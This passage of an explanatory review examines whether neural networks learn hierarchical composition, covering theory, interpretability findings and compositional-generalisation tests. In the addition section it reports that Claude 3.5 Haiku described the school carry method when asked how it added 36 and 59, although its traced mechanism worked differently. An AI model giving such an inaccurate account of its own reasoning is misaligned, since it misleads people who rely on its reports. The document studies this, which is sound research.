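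To test whether trained networks group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced the pairs in an input with random synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. They divided this change by the typical difference between two unrelated inputs, so a score near 1 means the swap changed the layer's activity about as much as switching to an unrelated input would, and a score near 0 means it changed the activity very little. The scores fell at the same training-set size as the error. The second layer became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, the third to swaps at the next level, and the fourth to swaps at the top.

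All three levels appeared at the same training-set size, even though each depends on the one below, because the lowest level needs the most examples. Once a network has grouped the lowest pairs, the remaining two-level task needs only 8 × 8² = 512 examples, and the network already has 4,096.

The agreement in timing doesn't prove that correlations cause the learning, so Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations by choosing rules that made every pair equally common in every class, at every level. The data were as hierarchical as before and the networks' layers still matched the hierarchy, but pair counts no longer provided any information. Deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs, especially when the alphabet had more than two symbols. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this task is parity, which gradient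 descent fails to learn for the same reason.

This failure matters at least as much as the success for the claim about general intelligence. As with Abbe's staircases, the lower levels have to correlate with the answer for learning to succeed. Randomly drawn rules nearly always produce such a correlation, so the figure of 4,096 examples depends partly on how the experimenters chose their rules.

### What has been proved

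The formula for *P** came from experiments and an approximate argument. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a convolutional network can learn such tasks from roughly *m*^L examples. The network has one layer per level, is given in advance the number of symbols to group, and is trained one layer at a time. It remains a conjecture that shallow networks must fail.

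Ren and colleagues also describe three conditions that should be enough for layer-by-layer learning to work more generally: the answer correlates with the lower-level parts, a lower layer doesn't mistake higher-level structure for its own, and fitting the lower part produces features that the next layer can use. They don't claim that learning is impossible without these conditions.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one below, can learn hierarchical models. The hierarchy does not have to be built into the network or its training method. But the examples must have many varied labels that cover many levels of the hierarchy, so the people who label the data supply much of the training signal for the intermediate levels.

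### Predicting the next symbol

Language models train by predicting what comes next, without class labels. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) used the same artificial strings but hid the last symbol and trained networks to predict it. They compared convolutional networks with transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models, in which every position can draw directly on every other.

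The levels did appear one after another in these experiments. Two symbols with the same parent are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens with each link of the tree that separates them. So a small training set reveals only the nearest relations, and a larger one reveals relations through more distant ancestors. One experiment used strings of 16 symbols, an alphabet of 16 symbols, and four synonyms for each symbol. For these settings, the theory gives the following rough thresholds, which the amount of training data must comfortably exceed.

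| Hidden levels recovered | Examples for a transformer | Examples for a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

A convolutional network needs less data because it reuses its weights. Once it has learned a rule from symbols near the end of the string, where correlations are strong, it can apply the rule everywhere. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this with networks that had the same local wiring but separate weights at each position. These improved as fast as the convolutional networks for two steps and then slowed to the transformers' rate. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Poggio and colleagues, reusing the weights mattered much less than using small patches, so the benefit evidently depends on the task.

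Averaged over the steps, the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks as a power of the number of examples. With these settings, a hundred times more data cuts it to a tenth for a transformer and to a hundredth for a convolutional network. The measured curves matched these predictions. Language models show similar patterns, known as scaling laws, when trained on more text.

Cagnetta and colleagues also tested what the networks had stored. They either replaced a hidden symbol with a different one or kept the symbol but expanded it into a different visible string. After each step in learning, the networks' final layer responded strongly when the symbol changed and hardly at all when only the string did, so it had retained the symbol but not the particular string that expressed it.

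Real words vary widely in frequency, so Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made some rules at one level much more frequent than others, following the same pattern. For classification, this replaced the sudden drop in error with a long, slow decline, because a network can't infer rare rules from common ones and needs examples of each. For next-symbol prediction, it changed the final loss but not how quickly the loss approached that value, which still depended on the hierarchy.

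### Trees that change shape

In all these tasks the tree has the same shape for every string, so a network can learn once which positions belong together. In natural language the shape varies, sometimes even for the same sentence. In "I saw him with the binoculars", the last three words may describe the seeing or the man, and each reading has its own tree.

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) let each symbol expand into two or three others. Three levels give 1,872 possible tree shapes. A pair that looks like a complete unit may be part of a triple. The best possible method works out which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of the string, then uses the rest of the string to rule out false candidates.

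Parley trained transformers on strings of every shape and tested them on the shape made only of triples, which accounts for about one training string in 8,000. The transformers again learned in stages, and the loss at each stage matched a value calculated in advance for a learner that had recovered a particular hidden level. Early in training, the networks used only their first few layers and neighbouring symbols. Later, the most abstract information was in the middle layers rather than the last ones, and the second half of the network turned it back into a prediction.

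In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used longer strings and fewer symbols, which makes the trees harder to recover. Their grammars have seven levels, and the hardest have only three symbols at each level below the root. Strings can reach 729 symbols, and the hardest grammar allows more than 10⁸⁰ different strings. Transformers the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned to continue strings while nearly always obeying the rules. The transformers did best when their attention used the distance between symbols and not just each symbol's absolute position. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that deep transformers can represent this kind of prediction, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show that training can find a good solution.

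Allen-Zhu and Li then used a simple linear formula to read the hidden symbols from the networks' final layer. For the hardest grammar, the formula gave the right symbol 93 to 100 per cent of the time for one of the better transformers, depending on the level, and 45 to 71 per cent of the time for a network with random weights. The transformers' attention also tended to run from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase next to it. A program that parses strings by joining solved stretches into longer ones needs the same connections. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence that the transformers use a similar method, but it has so many versions that they couldn't tell which one a network uses.

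The same networks performed badly when the beginning of a string contained errors, unless about a tenth of the training data had been corrupted too. So even if we know a network has learned a grammar almost perfectly, we can't tell from that how it will treat strings the grammar forbids. A related problem arises when the training data fit both a hierarchical explanation and a non-hierarchical one. The 2025 paper by Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues cites earlier experiments in which neither transformers nor recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical one.

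### Looking for the same structure in text and images

The experiments on artificial data show that deep networks can learn a hierarchy from correlations, but not that photographs or sentences have the same structure. The 2023 paper roughly checked its formula against CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody had measured the number of levels or synonyms, and with four levels the same formula gives about 6,000 to 500,000.

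Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, looked for a more specific sign of hierarchy using diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise. They added noise to an image or a passage of text, had the model remove it, and recorded which parts changed. In a hierarchy, changing a high-level symbol changes everything beneath it, so the theory predicts that the distance over which changes are correlated will peak at a particular noise level. They found this peak in both images and text. The evidence is indirect, since it doesn't identify the hidden symbols. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that covers these experiments, treats them as support for hierarchy but adds that real grammar may also require rules that depend on context.

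*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) tests part of the theory numerically on text. It measures how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) fades with distance, described by β, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows, described by γ. If more data helps mainly by making longer contexts usable, the removable loss should shrink in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −γ/(2β).

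The formula predicts an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Transformers trained on each collection improved at rates compatible with these figures, although the formula had not been adjusted to fit the results. It therefore succeeded in predicting a network's overall progress from its data, without anyone inspecting the network's weights. However, it covers contexts of a few tens of tokens and predicts only an average loss, not what a model will write.

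The result also doesn't require the data to have a tree structure. Hierarchical data produce correlations that fade in the right way, but the formula uses only the measured rates. Scaling laws in general are even weaker evidence of hierarchy. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found them in transformers trained on random walks between the nodes of a randomly connected network, where no grammar generates the sequence.

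*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) fits trees directly to text. Its models predict the next token by merging neighbouring tokens, then merging the results, and so on up a tree. They learn from the text what each merged unit should represent. On TinyStories, these models predicted about as well as seemed possible from contexts of up to roughly eight tokens, and better than shallow transformers of the same size. When the models could use many tree shapes, Das and colleagues could delete up to 95 per cent of the shapes at each level with little loss.

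With longer contexts, deep transformers outperformed the new models. Das and colleagues say the gap may simply reflect poor training methods for the new models. It could also mean that longer passages contain relations these trees can't capture, such as a pronoun that refers to someone named several sentences earlier.

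## What has been found inside trained networks

Allen-Zhu and Li knew which hidden symbols to look for in their transformers because they had written the grammar. Photographs and ordinary text don't come with a list of symbols, so researchers studying a network trained on them have to discover its units and work out how the units connect before they can ask whether the connections form levels.

### How to find a feature and test it

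A feature is a pattern inside a network that responds to a recognisable property of the input. It can be a single unit, often called a neuron, or a combination of several. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Some of its neurons seemed to detect curves, each at its own angle. To check, the researchers adjusted the pixels of an image until one of these neurons responded as strongly as possible, which produced an image of curves. The photographs that activated the neuron most also contained curves at the expected angle. Drawn curves activated it too, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started.

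These tests show what excites a neuron but not how the network computes its response. Olah and colleagues examined the weights to find out. They call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. A curve neuron has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors, laid out in the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand in the same pattern and got neurons that behaved much like the trained ones. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the network's curve-detecting algorithm as an artificial network of their own.

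A neuron might respond to curves without the rest of the network using that response. To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers switch the feature off or force it on and observe what else changes. If the network relies on a feature that represents Texas, switching it off should disrupt answers that depend on Texas but not others.

### Dog heads and cars

InceptionV1 is still the clearest example of a network that learned composition and pooling without being designed to. Detectors for lines and simple curves feed into curve detectors, which feed into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. In a later layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

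The dog circuit shows both operations. Over three layers, one set of neurons detects the parts of a dog's head facing left, a mirrored set detects them facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Neurons in the next layer respond to a head facing either way, so they pool over direction. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent produced this circuit, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any order, which would be like confusing "tomaso" with "somato".

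The circuits are short, with the curve circuit spanning two layers and the dog circuit four, and each has many smaller connections that the researchers left unexplained. They called their general claims speculative and said they had only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up, supports that claim for curves at least, reporting curve-detecting neurons in every vision model its authors explored in detail.

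### Features that overlap

Olah and colleagues also found neurons that did not fit a neat hierarchy. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the layer after the car neuron, the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They proposed that the network stored features in overlapping form, which saves space, and called this superposition.

Two units are enough to store three features this way. Each feature is assigned a direction in the plane of the two units' activity, 120 degrees from the other two. A feature's reading is how far the activity points in its direction. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come through at half strength. Overlap therefore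 causes little error when features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs in photographs of single objects.

When neurons have several meanings each, it is hard to identify a hierarchy from the weights. A connection between two neurons with five meanings each combines 25 connections between meanings, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which of them matter.

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the original researchers, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread the car circuit, the only example of its kind they had shown, because no later neuron reads the supposedly hidden car feature back out. The team had stated in 2020 that the cat-and-car neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars share. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*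 (2026). He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

The retraining shows that a tangled last layer isn't an unavoidable result of having too few neurons. It leaves open whether superposition is rare in general, and Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis.

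### From Dallas to Austin

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret than those in InceptionV1, so many researchers stopped reading them directly and trained a second network to translate their activity into more readable features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process it at each position. The second network imitates the MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it.

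They then take one prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed, and calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. With the nonlinear steps frozen at their values for that prompt, the contributions simply add up:

input to a feature = sum of (activity of each earlier feature × strength of its connection) + what the imitation missed + a constant

The researchers delete the small contributions and group related features by hand. The resulting diagram shows how the imitation reached its answer, and they treat it as a hypothesis about the real model.

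Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. In the diagram, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The diagram also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both the two steps and a shortcut.

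Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for saying a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain.

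This is composition, but not quite the kind in the letter example, because Texas is an intermediate step in reaching Austin rather than a part of it. Other findings look more like pooling. When the model supplied the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same middle-layer features were central to the computation in all three languages, while features near the beginning and end of the network were specific to one. Parley also found the most abstract information in the middle layers of small transformers.

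Some of the interventions had to be very strong. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism. They also couldn't trace how features change where attention goes, and an important interaction in the French example seemed to work that way.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", and they say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Later work has extended the method to other kinds of model, but its explanations are still narrow. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes both pictures and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026)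 applies it to image generators. Each diagram in *DifFRACT* explains one feature at one layer, one position and one step of noise removal, not a whole image.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One estimates the size of the answer and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other handles only the last digits, where a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one, and add the tens.

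Each route is compositional, since it builds later features from earlier ones. But an observer who assumed that the model follows the levels of ordinary arithmetic would have predicted the wrong mechanism, and the model's own description would have misled them further.

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, the feature helps produce the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the year to 1998. Advocates of hierarchy expect one small part to be reused in many larger computations, and this feature is a good example.

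Influence can also run from larger units to smaller ones. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model often has features active for the word that will end the line, such as "rabbit", and these influence the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they studied. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces feature circuits in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and finds more planning in the larger ones. Goertzel's design, in which instructions travel down as well as patterns up, resembles this more than a simple stack does.

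### Back to the neurons

If Cammarata is right about language models too, the translating network may be unnecessary. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job.

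Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show how much the second choice matters. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a random mixture when judged by what activates it, but its contribution has a single function, which is to promote the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

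Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions of neurons predict how the neurons behave. They had AI agents write a short description of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave it to another model. Using only the description, that model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom mentions the subject a neuron responds to, such as Colorado. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong responses with guesses based on the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. This is better evidence than a persuasive label, because a wrong description would fail the test.

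They also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Such a small share can make a model seem simpler than it is, because the number of neurons needed may still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share drops from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, yet the largest needs about twenty times as many neurons for each token. A small rise in average loss could also hide damage to something rare and important, which is similar to Loosemore's fear that builders would discard the untidy one per cent.

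The news report on Cammarata's essay quotes two sceptics. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate could be right even if individual neurons are readable, because understanding each neuron isn't enough to understand how they work together. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier.

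### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

Potts had already helped to produce some of the strongest evidence against an orderly stack. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) started from earlier results that were hard to reconcile with one. Andrey Gromov and colleagues had removed half of a language model's layers with little effect on its score in a broad knowledge test, although its mathematics suffered. Others had found that swapping neighbouring layers does little harm, except near the beginning and end of the model. If each layer built its units by combining those of the layer just below, swapping two layers would be like trying to form letter triples before the pairs exist.

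This is partly because transformers are residual networks, in which each layer only adds to a running total. A later layer can read anything already in the total, and skipping a layer removes only that layer's contribution. Composition can therefore happen between distant layers, and a model may tolerate the loss of most layers but still depend on a few.

Csordás and colleagues tested how layers depend on one another in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model on ten grade-school maths problems, skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers. It affected the prediction of the next word as much as skipping an earlier layer did, but had almost no effect on the words after that. The second half of the network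 seems mainly to refine the current prediction rather than produce intermediate results for later use.

They then asked whether harder problems use more depth. If *e* is the influence of layer *l* on later computation, their depth score is the average layer number weighted by influence:

depth score = (sum of l × e_l) / (sum of e_l)

If a model solved a four-step question by stacking four steps, its score should be higher than for a two-step question. With 20 questions at each level, the score didn't rise with the number of steps in factual questions or the difficulty of mathematics problems.

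The last experiment compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one from the same family by training simple linear formulas to predict the activity in each layer of the larger model from each layer of the smaller one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as those halfway up each model. The larger model's extra layers therefore appear to spread similar work over smaller steps.

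These findings don't rule out the Dallas result. Two steps can fit into the first half of a network, and a chain involving a few features may barely affect an average over every layer. Csordás and colleagues also found scattered pairs of layers in which one directly used the other's output. Small transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, so the architecture allows it. But their results count against the idea that a deeper language model has a taller hierarchy. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would not happen if every layer had its own vocabulary.

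Models can also compose reasoning steps in a written chain of thought instead of within their layers. Newer models may need to do this less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Measurements on Llama 3.1 may therefore underestimate how much composition newer models do internally.

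### One skull, two networks

A network that gives the right answer for every possible input may still lack the structure one would expect. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Because there are so few inputs, the response of every unit can also be displayed as a picture.

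The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a page of 15, with no fixed goal. The researchers copied the network's layout, gave the copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two outputs look identical, but the networks differ internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained copy contains unrelated patterns, and symmetry appears only at the final output.

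In the bred network, changing one weight makes the mouth taller, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight smears the picture and breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms, and "entangled" means that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

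The disorder remained when the researchers examined other combinations of units and when they changed the weights in random directions. They ran these checks because the trained network could have tidy features in mixtures of its units, which examining single units would miss.

The comparison shows that correct behaviour doesn't guarantee an orderly hierarchy, but it is weaker evidence about large models. Representing symmetry does little to help a network reproduce a single picture, whereas a language model has to handle addition in thousands of settings, so reusing one mechanism is more useful. Kumar and colleagues point to GPT-3, a model from 2020, which correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. That looks like fracture, although they inferred it only from the answers. The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude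 3.5 Haiku, found by inspecting the model, is evidence of a shared mechanism. Both may be present in the same network, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces fracture.

### What has a name

Researchers have found strong evidence of composition within parts of trained networks, especially where they could change an intermediate feature and predict the new answer. Nobody has documented a complete hierarchy in a large language model. The closest case is in vision, where Cammarata says he mostly understands his retrained InceptionV1. Even there, finding readable neurons in every layer doesn't show that each is built from the ones below, and neither labels nor interventions establish closure.

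The search also favours features that people can name. A researcher who sees a feature respond to a hundred passages about Texas will label it "Texas", but a feature that tracks a pattern with no name is likely to go unlabelled, or to fall in the part that the imitation missed. Some tools have this bias built in. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, translates activity in the middle layers into words from the model's vocabulary, so it can find an unspoken "Texas" but cannot display a concept that no word or short phrase expresses. Anthropic's own summary of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If most of the processing is automatic, the nameable features could look far more hierarchical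 than the network as a whole.

The teams best equipped to settle the question now have other priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability group said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts.

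## Whether general-purpose models recombine what they have learned

A network that builds wholes from parts should be able to handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. Researchers can therefore test for composition without examining the network's internals. They were debating whether neural networks could generalise this way long before there were language models to test.

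### John loves Mary

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and believed it arises because thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are. An engineer could wire a network to represent both thoughts, or just as easily only one. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) quotes Fodor's later remark that the theory behind such networks is "absolutely indifferent" between the two designs.

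Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 that a network can at least store the structure. Give each person a list of numbers, and give the roles of lover and loved a list each. Multiply each person's list by the list for their role and add the resulting tables:

S = John · loverᵀ + Mary · lovedᵀ

If the two role lists are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying *S* by the lover list returns exactly the numbers for John. Swapping the roles gives a different table, which stands for "Mary loves John". *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) cites this as proof that lists of numbers can hold symbolic structures without loss. It also cites David Chalmers, who argued in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was too strong, because it would also rule out networks wired to imitate a symbol system, which they accepted were possible.

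Smolensky's method shows that networks can be systematic, but not that they have to be. Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that symbol systems don't have to be systematic either. A machine with the words "John", "Mary" and "loves" could be programmed to write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John", so it would build sentences from parts without being systematic. Knowing that a system uses composition therefore isn't enough to predict which new combinations it can handle, which is a problem for the claim that hierarchy makes behaviour predictable.

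Eponon and colleagues conclude that today's AI is systematic only because of added techniques, such as written reasoning, and that its basic design doesn't guarantee that it will be. That may be true, but a trained network's abilities come from its training as well as its design, and an explanation of them can draw on both.

### Jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni addressed this dispute experimentally in 2018 with SCAN, a test that asks a network to translate short commands into actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) distinguishes two abilities that such tests measure. It defines systematicity as combining known parts in new ways, as when someone who knows "red" and "car" understands "red car", and productivity as handling longer combinations than any seen before.

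In the best-known version of SCAN, the network learns "run", "run twice", "walk twice" and many other commands, but sees "jump" only on its own. It then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni's networks were nearly perfect when the test commands were a random sample of all commands, but got about one per cent right when the commands combined "jump" with other words. They also failed most commands that required more actions than any command in training.

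*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes one explanation, that standard training assumes the test examples will come from the same source as the training examples. In SCAN's training data, "jump" appears only by itself, so a network that treats it as a command that always stands alone fits the data as well as one that treats it like "run". People choose the second interpretation because they already know how verbs work.

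In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave a network similar experience by training a standard transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with new word meanings. Suppose "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles, and "lug" means a blue circle. The network has to work out that "lug fep" means three blue circles. Memorising the words was useless because their meanings kept changing, but practice at recombining them helped. The trained network did about as well as people on puzzles of this kind, and a version trained for SCAN made almost no mistakes on the "jump" test. It still failed on commands longer than those in training.

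*From Frege to chatGPT* notes a possible objection that such networks never generalise beyond their training, because they have practised the skill being tested. The same could be said of a child who has been combining words for years. Both SCAN results are now mainly of historical interest, because they came from small networks trained on one artificial task, while language models learn from far more varied text.

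### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested large models on tasks with many dependent steps: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55 per cent. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems got larger.

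Dziri and colleagues tested whether more practice would help by training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications of up to three digits by three. It became almost perfect at those sizes but failed sharply at larger ones. Performance on larger problems didn't improve when the training examples included the steps of long multiplication, or when training continued well past the point where accuracy had levelled off.

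Some wrong answers were partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 347 × 268 ends in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. The first digit is also fairly easy to guess from the leading digits. The models learned these shortcuts, which resemble the two routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. The shortcuts are enough for addition, but in multiplication they leave the middle digits unknown. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of familiar calculations instead of applying a general method.

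They also argued that errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability *e* and nothing corrects it, the chance of completing *n* steps correctly is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one per cent per step, a 100-step calculation succeeds 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step one almost never does. But if the model checks its work and catches 99 per cent of its mistakes, the effective error rate drops to 0.01 per cent per step, and the 100-step calculation succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

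Developers have since trained models in ways that encourage checking. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning rewards them when the answer is right. They can try a second method, detect a contradiction and revise earlier steps. Many can also run code to do the multiplication. Such models now produce proofs with far more dependent steps than a five-digit multiplication, so the failures of 2023 were not a general limit on transformers.

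The narrower finding, that training on small problems did not teach GPT-3 a method that worked on larger ones, still stands. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a small GPT-2 model with written steps, then gradually removed the steps as training continued. The model then multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy without writing out the steps. It had learned to do them internally, but it had trained on numbers of that length, so the result does not show that it could multiply longer ones.

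### When more data and larger models help

Early evidence on scale was discouraging. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study in which language models were trained further to turn sentences into formal representations. Larger models did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When the models instead learned from examples in the prompt, larger ones did better, but smaller models with further training still outperformed them.

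Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, controlled the data much more tightly. They made a set of modules, each a table of weights, and added a few together to get the weights of a small network. The learner had to reproduce what that network does. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and more than 900,000 ways to choose six from 32. The learner was trained on some combinations and tested on the rest.

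Redhardt and colleagues found that networks with two or four hidden layers, and no special design for composition, learned to handle new combinations of modules. More training tasks and larger networks both helped, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. In one experiment, the networks accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs on new combinations, whether the researchers named the active modules, described them in a sentence or gave examples of the task. The researchers also proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of modules, though the proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a network.

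Success depended on which combinations were in the training data. Every module had to appear, and modules that appeared only rarely caused a noticeable drop in accuracy. The combinations also had to be connected, meaning that no group of modules appeared only with other members of the same group. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a network represents a coloured shape by adding a list of numbers for the colour to one for the shape. Then

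red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle

so three combinations determine the fourth. With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations determine all 100. But if five of the colours appear only with five of the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, this breaks down. One could add a constant to every colour in the first group and subtract it from every shape in that group without changing any training example. The prediction for a colour from one group with a shape from the other would change, however, and nothing in the data says which prediction is right.

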